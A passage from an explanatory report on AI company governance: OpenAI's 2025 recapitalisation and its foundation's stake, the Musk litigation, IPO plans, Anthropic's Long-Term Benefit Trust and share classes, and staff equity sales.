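By 2024 the caps were making it harder for OpenAI to raise money. In October it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, from investors who could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese technology group SoftBank agreed to lead a further $40 billion investment, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. These investors wanted ordinary shares that had no limit on gains and that they could one day sell on a stock market. To issue such shares, OpenAI had to replace the nonprofit's claim on everything above the caps.

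### How a charity exchanges its claim

A charity may not transfer its property to private investors for less than it is worth. When a company under a charity's control wants to issue ordinary shares, financial advisers therefore estimate the value of the charity's existing claim. The company then cancels the claim and gives the charity new shares of equal value. If the company is worth $100 million and the advisers value the claim at $30 million, the charity gets 30 percent of the shares. If the claim was really worth $40 million, the other shareholders have gained $10 million at the charity's expense. The state attorney general can sue to stop an unfair exchange.

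American states had handled large conversions before, mostly of hospitals and health insurers. When Blue Cross of California became a for-profit business in 1996, two new foundations received about $3 billion. But advisers can value an insurer by comparing its premiums and reserves with those of its competitors. OpenAI's nonprofit owned things that are not traded and so had no market price: a claim on profits above caps that might never be reached, the right to withhold AGI from Microsoft, and control of the company.

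### The first plan and Musk's bid

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), which would run the business. The nonprofit would no longer control the company. It would receive shares at a value set by independent advisers and spend its wealth on charitable work in health care, education and science. Press reports suggested the nonprofit might get about a quarter of the shares, worth around $40 billion at the October valuation.

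On 10 February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, 62 percent of the October valuation. The directors could refuse on the ground that their duty was to the mission. But they were already planning to give up control in exchange for shares, and they would have had trouble convincing two attorneys general that $40 billion was a fair price while Musk's group was offering more than twice as much in cash.

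The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later. Musk's lawyers had said he would withdraw it if OpenAI stopped the conversion, so he may have cared more about blocking the plan than about completing the purchase. In its 2025 counterclaims against him, OpenAI called the offer "a sham bid".

Musk's bid had little visible effect on the final price. The nonprofit ended up with 26 percent, hardly more than the quarter reported before the offer. Its shares were worth about $130 billion, mainly because investors had raised their valuation of the company to $500 billion. The bid may have mattered more because it drew attention to the value of control, which the nonprofit did not sell.

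### The reversal

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control after all. It credited discussions with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change more directly to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of charities under state law, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". She had opened her review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the finances.

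After the reversal, OpenAI still planned to drop the profit caps and give everyone ordinary stock, so the nonprofit and Microsoft had to agree on how much each would receive. OpenAI and Microsoft announced an outline agreement in September, and the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC.

| Holder | Part of the shares | Value at $500 billion |
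|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26%, plus a warrant | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion |
| Staff and other investors | About 47% | $235 billion |

The Foundation holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

### Microsoft's new terms

Microsoft exchanged a return capped at about $92 billion, with the cap rising each year, for uncapped shares worth $135 billion. It had committed $13 billion, so on paper it had made more than ten times its money. It also kept rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models that OpenAI builds after reaching AGI. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, but Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

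The old contract had let OpenAI's board declare that the company had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any such declaration. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified it. The panel makes a self-serving declaration by OpenAI less likely, but a declaration now has much less effect. The charity would have kept AGI for itself under the 2019 design, whereas the new terms let Microsoft, its largest commercial partner, use the first AGI models for as long as the licence lasts.

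In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI changed their deal again. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. These payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, so a declaration of AGI would not end them.

### Whether 26 percent was a fair exchange

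Let V be everything the company will ever pay out and C the sum of all the caps. Once V exceeded C, the nonprofit's old claim was worth roughly V − C. Its new shares are worth 0.26V. The new shares are better when

0.26V > V − C, or V < C / 0.74, which is about 1.35C.

The nonprofit therefore gains from the exchange if OpenAI does moderately well but loses if OpenAI does extremely well. OpenAI never published C, so the break-even point is uncertain. David Schizer's estimate for Musk's side implies a C of $269 billion under the 2023 agreement, or $669 billion after five yearly increases of 20 percent. The table leaves out the roughly 2 percent the nonprofit would have received below the caps.

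| Total paid out | Old claim, C = $269 billion | Old claim, C = $669 billion | 26 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $331 billion | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2,731 billion | $2,331 billion | $780 billion |

The nonprofit breaks even at a valuation of about $364 billion under the first assumption and $905 billion under the second. At the closing valuation of $500 billion, it therefore lost value in the trade under the first assumption and gained value under the second.

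A valuation also averages over good and bad outcomes, which favours the old claim. Suppose OpenAI has an even chance of paying out $1 trillion or nothing. Its average payout is $500 billion, and 26 percent of that is $130 billion. But with C at $269 billion, the old claim pays $731 billion half the time, or about $366 billion on average.

The main counterargument is that V would have been smaller if the caps had stayed. Investors had made much of their money conditional on the change, and without that money OpenAI might have fallen behind its competitors. Some investors might have accepted a cap, but this would have raised C. If those who committed $46.6 billion in 2024 and 2025 had agreed to a cap of three times their money, C would have risen by about $140 billion. The break-even point would then have been about $553 billion, above the closing valuation.

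The warrant makes the calculation harder still, because OpenAI has not said how many shares the Foundation would receive. If the share price rose tenfold over 15 years, or about 17 percent a year, and the number of shares stayed the same, the company would be worth $5 trillion and the Foundation's 26 percent would be worth $1.3 trillion, before any extra shares. The nonprofit's old claim would have been worth $4.7 trillion if the caps had stayed fixed at a total of $269 billion. But if the caps had grown by 20 percent a year for 15 years, they would have totalled $4.1 trillion and left the nonprofit less than $900 billion. Whether the public lost or gained therefore depends partly on a clause about the caps' growth that OpenAI had not announced.

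Moelis presumably had the real figures, but neither state's account of the settlement includes them, so outsiders cannot check whether the exchange was fair.

### What the two states secured

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before the closing, sets out the conditions in 28 numbered paragraphs, starting with a promise to keep the headquarters in California and later covering control and safety.

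The Foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole", so other shareholders might be able to remove them too. The Foundation would still choose the replacements. Selling more ordinary shares dilutes the Foundation's claim on profits but does not affect its power to appoint directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares that carry a vote on directors, except for certain shares issued in acquisitions.

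The Foundation keeps control for as long as its directors want to, because only its board can decide to give up the Class N shares and nothing in the memorandum forbids the board to do so.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit a model's release. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over safety matters. The memorandum does not expressly let the committee stop a training run or the use of a model inside OpenAI. The committee's general power to require safety measures might cover both, but its clearest power is over release, and a capable model could cause harm before then.

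The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot serve as a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". On other questions, such as prices or acquisitions, they must weigh those interests against the public benefit, as an ordinary PBC's directors must on every question. Many decisions could fit either category. If the company moves computers from safety research to a popular product, one director could call it a safety question and another a budgeting question. The memorandum doesn't say who settles such a disagreement.

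The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a weakening of its Class N rights or a move out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense, but has no veto under this provision and would probably have to go to court within three weeks to object. For material changes to the safety committee's authority, the memorandum requires "advance notice" but doesn't specify how many days. Senior people at the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission every year.

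The attorney general's office can enforce these promises, whereas DeepMind's agreement with Google had no outside enforcer. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes over the memorandum, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But the office has to find out about a breach before it can act, and it agreed to the memorandum relying solely on information and promises that OpenAI said were accurate.

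### Control on paper and in practice

The attorneys general saw the settlement as keeping the nonprofit in charge and making it very rich. Jennings said the commitments would ensure that the nonprofit's safety mission came first throughout OpenAI. The Foundation can use the company's research, models and staff for free, and if the two disagree about what it reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI describes the Foundation as one of the best-funded charities in history.

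Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that had asked the states to intervene, called the Foundation's control of the company illusory. The best evidence for this view is the overlap between the two boards. At the closing, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. California required only one more director to serve solely on the Foundation's board, and allowed a year for the change. Most Foundation directors are therefore supposed to supervise a board they sit on. They must take annual training on how their duties on the two boards differ, which the company's compliance officer helps provide.

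The old board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 also supports the critics. The board had undisputed legal power to remove him, but he returned within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. A board with the power to appoint directors may hesitate to use it again if the researchers could leave in response.

The legal rights still have value despite the critics' objections. Investors who own 74 percent of the shares cannot elect a board to overrule the safety committee, whereas shareholders in an ordinary PBC could. Under the first plan, the nonprofit would have had no such protection. A future Foundation board with more independent members could use the same rights more forcefully without needing new ones. The current overlap makes this less likely, because the Foundation's directors choose their own successors.

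Another difficulty is that nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares. If the committee halted an important model and the share price fell by a fifth, a $200 billion stake would lose $40 billion in value. Under the old caps, the nonprofit would have lost little from a halt while OpenAI's profits were modest, but once profits exceeded the caps, it would have borne the whole loss. The new arrangement gives it a steadier financial interest in the company's success, including when it ought to be willing to halt a model.

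### What the Foundation has spent

At the closing, the Foundation pledged $25 billion for research on diseases and for "AI resilience", meaning protection against the risks of AI. It gave no timetable. In December 2025 it awarded $40.5 million to 208 community nonprofits, and in March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

At Musk's trial, OpenAI's lawyers repeatedly pointed to the nonprofit's stake in the company, worth roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. That was about 23 percent of the company's $852 billion valuation, which suggests that new share sales had already diluted the original 26 percent. Spending $1 billion a year would use half a percent of the stake. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their investments each year, which would be $10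 billion here. But OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its taxes as a public charity, and public charities are exempt from that rule.

The Foundation has a practical reason to start slowly, since it can't pay grants with shares that hardly anyone can trade, and selling a large block privately might mean accepting a lower price. Even so, the $40.5 million in grants was about 0.03 percent of the value of its shares at the closing.

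### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk sued in 2024, before the restructuring, and the case reached trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. He argued that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by moving the nonprofit's staff and intellectual property into a company that enriched insiders. He wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit business. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

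OpenAI replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm and was now trying to hurt a competitor. Its lawyers also argued that his $38 million in donations had come without conditions, so there was no trust for him to enforce. If a general gift to a charity with a stated mission creates no enforceable trust, a donor who wants a laboratory to remain a nonprofit has to make that a condition of the gift.

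After a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had known about the conduct he complained of for more than three years before he sued. It did not decide the merits of his claims, and The Decoder (2026) noted that the verdict form showed answers only to the questions about timing. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding on 18 May and dismissed the claims.

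Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Fortune (2026), the judge indicated that an appeal would be difficult because when Musk learned of the conduct is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn such findings. A week after the verdict, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were also preparing for a possible second phase of the case on his antitrust claims.

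The result left the restructuring in place without a court ruling that it was lawful. Nobody else is well placed to seek such a ruling. The two officials with the clearest right to sue on the charity's behalf had already agreed not to object, although California's agreement depended on OpenAI having disclosed all the material facts.

### Plans for a stock market listing

Three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the general public. A confidential filing lets a company discuss its draft with regulators before investors see it. The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026) reported a target valuation of up to $1 trillion and that trading could begin as early as September.

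By the end of June OpenAI was reportedly considering a delay of its IPO until 2027. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for the higher valuation. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 but gave a different reason. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning that AI companies were moving recklessly, and Altman said that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". Investors had by then put more than $180 billion into the company, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). The safety concerns may have been sincere, but they cannot explain why OpenAI was already considering a delay in June.

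OpenAI went back to private investors instead. In September it hoped to sell $30 billion of shares at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it later lowered its goal to no more than $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report of 1 December that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time to commit the rest. One financial adviser said that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest. OpenAI had moved its listing to the first half of 2027.

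A stock market listing is not expressly among the decisions that need the Foundation's approval or the events that require notice to California. The Foundation could still prevent one by appointing directors who opposed it, but it has good reason to want one, because it could then sell shares steadily to pay for its grants. Outsiders would gain because OpenAI would have to publish its accounts and its charter, including the exact rights of the Class N shares. But a daily share price could put pressure on the Foundation's safety committee when it decides whether to release a model.

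## Anthropic's trust and share classes

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, with no cap on investors' returns. It sold shares to the public in November 2026, before OpenAI did, and had no charity to compensate first. Those shares carry a full claim on profits, but in practice their buyers cannot choose any of the company's seven directors. A trust with no financial stake elects four of them, and the co-founders can decide who gets the other three seats.

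### The trust before the listing

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. It had concluded that being a public benefit corporation was not enough while shareholders could still replace the directors, so it created a special share, Class T, with the right to elect and remove some of them. It gave this share to the trust, whose trustees own no part of the company.

The trust's power was to grow in stages, as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, until the trust could elect a majority of the board. It chose Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, as a director in 2024, and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. According to Zinner, the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026.

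It has not always used that right in full. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, when a contributor to the online forum LessWrong described the board seat by seat (loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*). For more than four months, the trust therefore lacked the majority it was entitled to elect. Three of the six remaining directors, Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, came from the trust. Holders of common shares had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and outside investors had elected Yasmin Razavi. The charter let the chief executive break a tie, so Dario Amodei would normally have decided a three-to-three vote.

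The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, who left in 2024. The only one of the five who remains is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and now chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, are also trustees. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The fifth seat was vacant at the time of the listing.

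Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote, but must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee.

In early October, the agreement that governs the trust was still private, as was a separate voting agreement that, loops suggested, might limit the trust's choice of directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to warn the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could then presumably ask its directors to object.

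### The five classes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's structure as "novel" and sets out five classes of common stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
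| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, from one share | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Full, the same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, from one share | None |

The general vote covers most of what shareholders decide, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose.

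Without Class F, the founders would have lost control in the listing. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares. The company has roughly 17 billion Class A and Class N shares, so the founders together own about 10 percent of it, and they have pledged to give most of that away. Musk needs a little over 9 percent of SpaceX in ten-vote shares to outvote everyone else, but an Anthropic founder can part with 98 percent of their shares and still have a say over Class F. Issuing new shares does not dilute that say either.

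The seven members of the founders' company are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to cast the Class F vote, so any four can control it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. Anthropic says it gives these seven people so much power because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a repost of a Reuters report.

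Class F lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. If the majority rule still applied when only three were left, two people could cast 50.1 percent of the vote. Class T has no expiry date. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, which gives the buyer a vote.

### One board election

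Suppose a hedge fund wants Anthropic to release its models faster and nominates three candidates for the seats filled by general vote. Even if the fund bought every Class A share, or persuaded every holder to support them, each candidate would get only 49.9 percent of the vote. The founders' company holds a single share that carries the other 50.1 percent, so it could elect three other people. The trust fills the remaining four seats without a shareholder vote.

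The public could decide the election only if the founders failed to agree. Suppose three founders support the hedge fund's candidate, three oppose, and one abstains. The Class F share then follows the split among the Class A shares. If 60 percent of the Class A votes go to the candidate, so do 60 percent of the Class F votes, and the candidate wins. With seven founders, a vote between two candidates can tie only if somebody abstains or has left.

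The trust's majority is four seats out of seven, but Zinner notes that one of the four requires additional approval, so the trust can fill only three entirely by its own choice. If it cannot get approval for a fourth director, it loses its majority, as it did when Kreps left.

When Class F lapses, Class A holders will be able to win the general seats, but slowly. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report carried by KSL. An investor who wanted to replace the founders' directors might need several annual elections, and would still face a majority chosen by the trust. Most large American companies have abandoned staggered boards because they make directors less responsive to shareholders. Anthropic wants that effect because it has long worried about AI falling into the wrong hands.

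### Who can override the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described the design as an experiment and said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. loops found no such provision in the charter that applied just before the listing. That charter required the trust's agreement, as well as large majorities of several other classes, to turn Class T into ordinary shares. The provision for overruling the trustees was therefore presumably in the private trust agreement.

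Since the listing, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Any one founder could therefore block dissolution, although four founders can control the Class F vote on other matters.

Whether the second condition limits the founders' power depends on who counts as a voting shareholder. In an ordinary general vote, the founders' 50.1 percent would satisfy it automatically. It is a check only if the company leaves out Class F or counts another class separately. The deciding votes may belong to the employees' Class E shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Class E votes only on certain limited matters, which probably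 include this one.

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, described to NPR how such a vote might come about. In his example, Anthropic has built a very advanced model, and the trust's directors want to spend a couple of months on further tests while others want to release it. The founders and employees could then "ally against the trustee" and remove the trust's power. If the general vote afterwards filled all seven seats, the founders would control the entire board.

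The founders and staff might not need to hold the vote, because directors who knew it would succeed might give way beforehand. OpenAI's staff had no formal power over its board in November 2023, but their threat to leave was enough to bring Altman back. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat and would probably also have votes. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when profit and the mission conflict. Four directors can, provided the trust has filled all its seats and the founders and staff are not united against them.

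The override protects the trust from outside investors. Funds that disliked the trustees could not dissolve the trust unless every founder agreed, however many Class A shares the funds bought. The founders also know more about the company's models than any outside shareholder does. But the founders and staff own a great deal of stock, so the people who can remove the trustees would lose money if the trustees delayed a profitable model.

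Anthropic has also planned for the loss of Class T. If someone with no commitment to the mission obtained that share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, though these would leave them wide discretion, as in any PBC.

### The November 2026 listing

Anthropic first offered its shares at $70 to $78, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). Demand was strong enough for the company to set the price at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began on the Nasdaq exchange the next day. The company and a few existing holders sold 980 million shares for about $81 billion. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Vonk cites a press estimate that the price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion.

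The public offering therefore covered only 6 or 7 percent of the company. The prospectus warned buyers that Class A holders generally could not affect the outcome of a shareholder vote or an election of directors, "regardless of how they vote". The share price still rose to $88.91 by the end of the second day.

On 20 November Anthropic also completed the sale of 313 million Class N shares, at the same price, for a total of $26.0 billion. The buyers were seven technology companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. Five of them already sold chips or computing to Anthropic, directly or through partners, while Micron makes memory and TSMC makes chips for the whole industry.

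Zinner calculates that $12.5 billion of the private sale, nearly half, was financing that Anthropic had already disclosed. Google paid about $10 billion, but this halved the $20 billion of further financing that Anthropic could have requested from it. AMD had earlier agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and the $2.5 billion it paid in November counts towards that sum. Anthropic did gain by getting the cash at once, without having to meet conditions first.

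### Suppliers as shareholders

Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, before a slight dilution from the banks' extra shares. Amazon acquired its stake through earlier investments and took no part in the private sale. The stake was worth more than $200 billion at the offer price but carries no general vote, unlike the shares sold on the Nasdaq.

Anthropic had good reason to withhold votes from these companies. Google builds competing models and Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so either might use a board seat to help a rival. If they sold their stakes, the buyers could vote, but this would only divide the Class A votes among more shareholders, and the founders would still have 50.1 percent.

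A supplier can also apply pressure through its contracts. Anthropic's agreements set out when it can draw financing, which deliveries release a payment, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers loans to help pay for it, and since November has owned about $1 billion of stock. Zinner cautions that having these rights does not mean any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But Microsoft pushed OpenAI towards commercial products by controlling its next round of funding, even though it had no vote on OpenAI's board either.

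Anthropic's large bills make this more of a concern. By Zinner's account, existing contracts require it to pay about $70.7 billion between October 2026 and September 2027. Its commitments over a much longer period total roughly $900 billion, almost entirely for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic orders computers well before it expects to need them, so if it delayed a model for safety reasons, it would still have to pay for the machines meant to run it. A long pause would also reduce the suppliers' sales and the value of their shares.

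However, the listing raised enough money for Anthropic to afford a short pause. The $117 billion it kept after fees would cover those payments for about 20 months at the first year's rate. Mowshowitz reports that the company already had $131 billion on hand in October and that its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year. A delay of several months would be expensive but would not leave Anthropic dependent on its suppliers' leniency. That could happen if the delay lasted several years, because later payments will probably be larger and investors may not want to cover them.

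### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth $70 billion at the offer price, more than half of what the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth when OpenAI restructured.

The OpenAI Foundation both oversees safety and owns shares that might lose value if it halted a model. Anthropic has separated these roles. Its trust can elect directors who would stop a release, but it has no shares that would lose value as a result. The fund has such shares but no general vote. Anthropic's trustees therefore have less of a conflict of interest than the Foundation's directors.

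The fund's benefit to the public will depend on who chooses the recipients. Managers who controlled the gifts could favour causes that also improve the company's reputation, or avoid paying for research that might embarrass it. Independent directors would have less reason to do either, though the fund's value would still depend on Anthropic's success. Shares sold to outsiders would become Class A shares, so large gifts would gradually put more voting stock into circulation without weakening the founders' majority.

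### Protection and accountability

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain the case for the structure to the Associated Press. Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth. Gadinis said in Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they considered Musk the wrong owner for a public forum. A PBC's directors may refuse such an offer. At Anthropic, a bidder also could not replace them afterwards by buying shares.

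Investors do not necessarily lose money when founders keep voting control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This does not prove that unequal votes improve a company, because founders whose businesses are already doing very well can demand more control from investors eager to buy the shares.

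This protection also means that few people can make Anthropic keep its promises. At the opening of trading, Dario Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and "will not bend to either business nor political pressure". The share structure makes that promise easier to keep but gives the public no way to enforce it. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic also has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, thought the real test would come when that benefit became costly.

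Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it is exempt from some of the usual requirements for independent directors. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating and governance committee, which gets advance notice of new trustees.

Some critics worry more that the trustees will be too powerful. Fortune (2026) describes a paper on the "Ben & Jerry's risk", co-written by the law professor Jesse Fried. When the food company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission and who chose their own successors. The paper warns that such guardians can harm investors and achieve the opposite of what they intended. Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors, and ordinary shareholders cannot vote them out.

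Fried's and Tallarita's concerns call for opposite remedies. The power of the founders and staff to dissolve the trust would be a useful safeguard if the trustees made a foolish decision, but it could remove the last obstacle to releasing a dangerous model if the trustees were right about the danger. No voting rule can allow dissolution only in the first case, so much depends on whether the trustees and their directors can judge the evidence and explain their decision to the staff.

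Anthropic says it intends the trust to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four current trustees have strong records in public institutions, health, economics and physics, but none made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

The trustees do not have to assess models themselves if they choose directors who can. But the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has long, relevant experience of deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell, but he would have to rely heavily on Anthropic's own researchers to explain what a new model might do. Several of the founders are among the leading experts in that field. If they wanted to release a model, the directors would need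 advice from elsewhere to challenge them, and the trust could use its vacant seat to appoint someone who knows where to find such advice.

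## Staff shares and founders' pledges

OpenAI's staff have never had a vote on its board, but in November 2023 they pressured the directors into reinstating the chief executive whom the board had just dismissed. Most of the staff held claims on the company's profits that would be worth little if it collapsed. Equity of this kind lets a laboratory hire people it could not afford to pay in cash, and it also gives them a personal interest in decisions they have no formal power to make.

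### Profit participation units

Start-ups usually pay their staff partly in options, which let them buy shares later at a fixed price, or in restricted stock units, which turn into shares after a period of work. OpenAI's capped-profit company was a partnership and had no ordinary shares. Sherwood News explains that the company instead offered profit participation units, which entitled staff to part of its profits. Holders paid nothing to exercise them, and any gain on a sale was typically taxed as a capital gain, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a guide by the wealth adviser Aspiriant.

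OpenAI capped the units, as it did investors' stakes. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* puts the limit for the earliest employees at 100 times. Later recruits reportedly had a limit of ten times, so a $2 million grant could pay out at most $20 million. Musk put OpenAI's value at $30 billion in March 2023. Someone who joined on the later terms at that valuation would have reached the cap when the company was worth about $300 billion, ignoring dilution. By October 2025 investors valued it at $500 billion. Many staff therefore stood to gain from that month's restructuring, which converted their units into common stock. Since then OpenAI has often granted restricted stock units instead.

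### Organised share sales

A claim on profits pays nothing while a company is losing money. OpenAI's staff could not sell their claims on a stock market, so they got cash through tender offers, in which a buyer names a price and the company decides who may sell and how much.

| Sale | Buyer | Company's valuation | Amount sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | SoftBank | $157 billion | About $1.5 billion |
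| October 2025 | Outside investors | $500 billion | $6.6 billion |
| August 2026 | OpenAI itself | $852 billion | About $7 billion |

About 400 current and former OpenAI employees could sell shares to SoftBank at $210 each if they had received their equity more than two years earlier (Fortune, 2024). The average was nearly $4 million per person. More than 600 people sold shares in October 2025. According to The Cryptonomist's *$6.6B OpenAI secondary share sale values the company at $852B* (2026), 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. Those sales add up to about a third of the $6.6 billion total.

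The sales are partly meant to keep people from leaving. Fortune (2025) noted that Meta was offering researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that a chance to sell might persuade OpenAI's staff to turn them down. Selling might also encourage people to leave, since someone with $30 million can afford to resign. Staff sold much less in 2025 than the $10 billion or more that OpenAI had allowed, which suggests that many expected the price to keep rising.

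The 2026 sale was different because OpenAI itself bought the shares, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's report *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). The $7 billion equaled nearly 6 percent of the $122 billion that OpenAI had raised in March, money it could otherwise have spent on computing. Anthropic's staff could also sell shares earlier that year but sold fewer than investors wanted to buy, perhaps because they were waiting for the listing.

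### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit (Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed Altman and removed him from the board. Nobody seriously disputed their authority, since the nonprofit controlled the company. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. They gave little public explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

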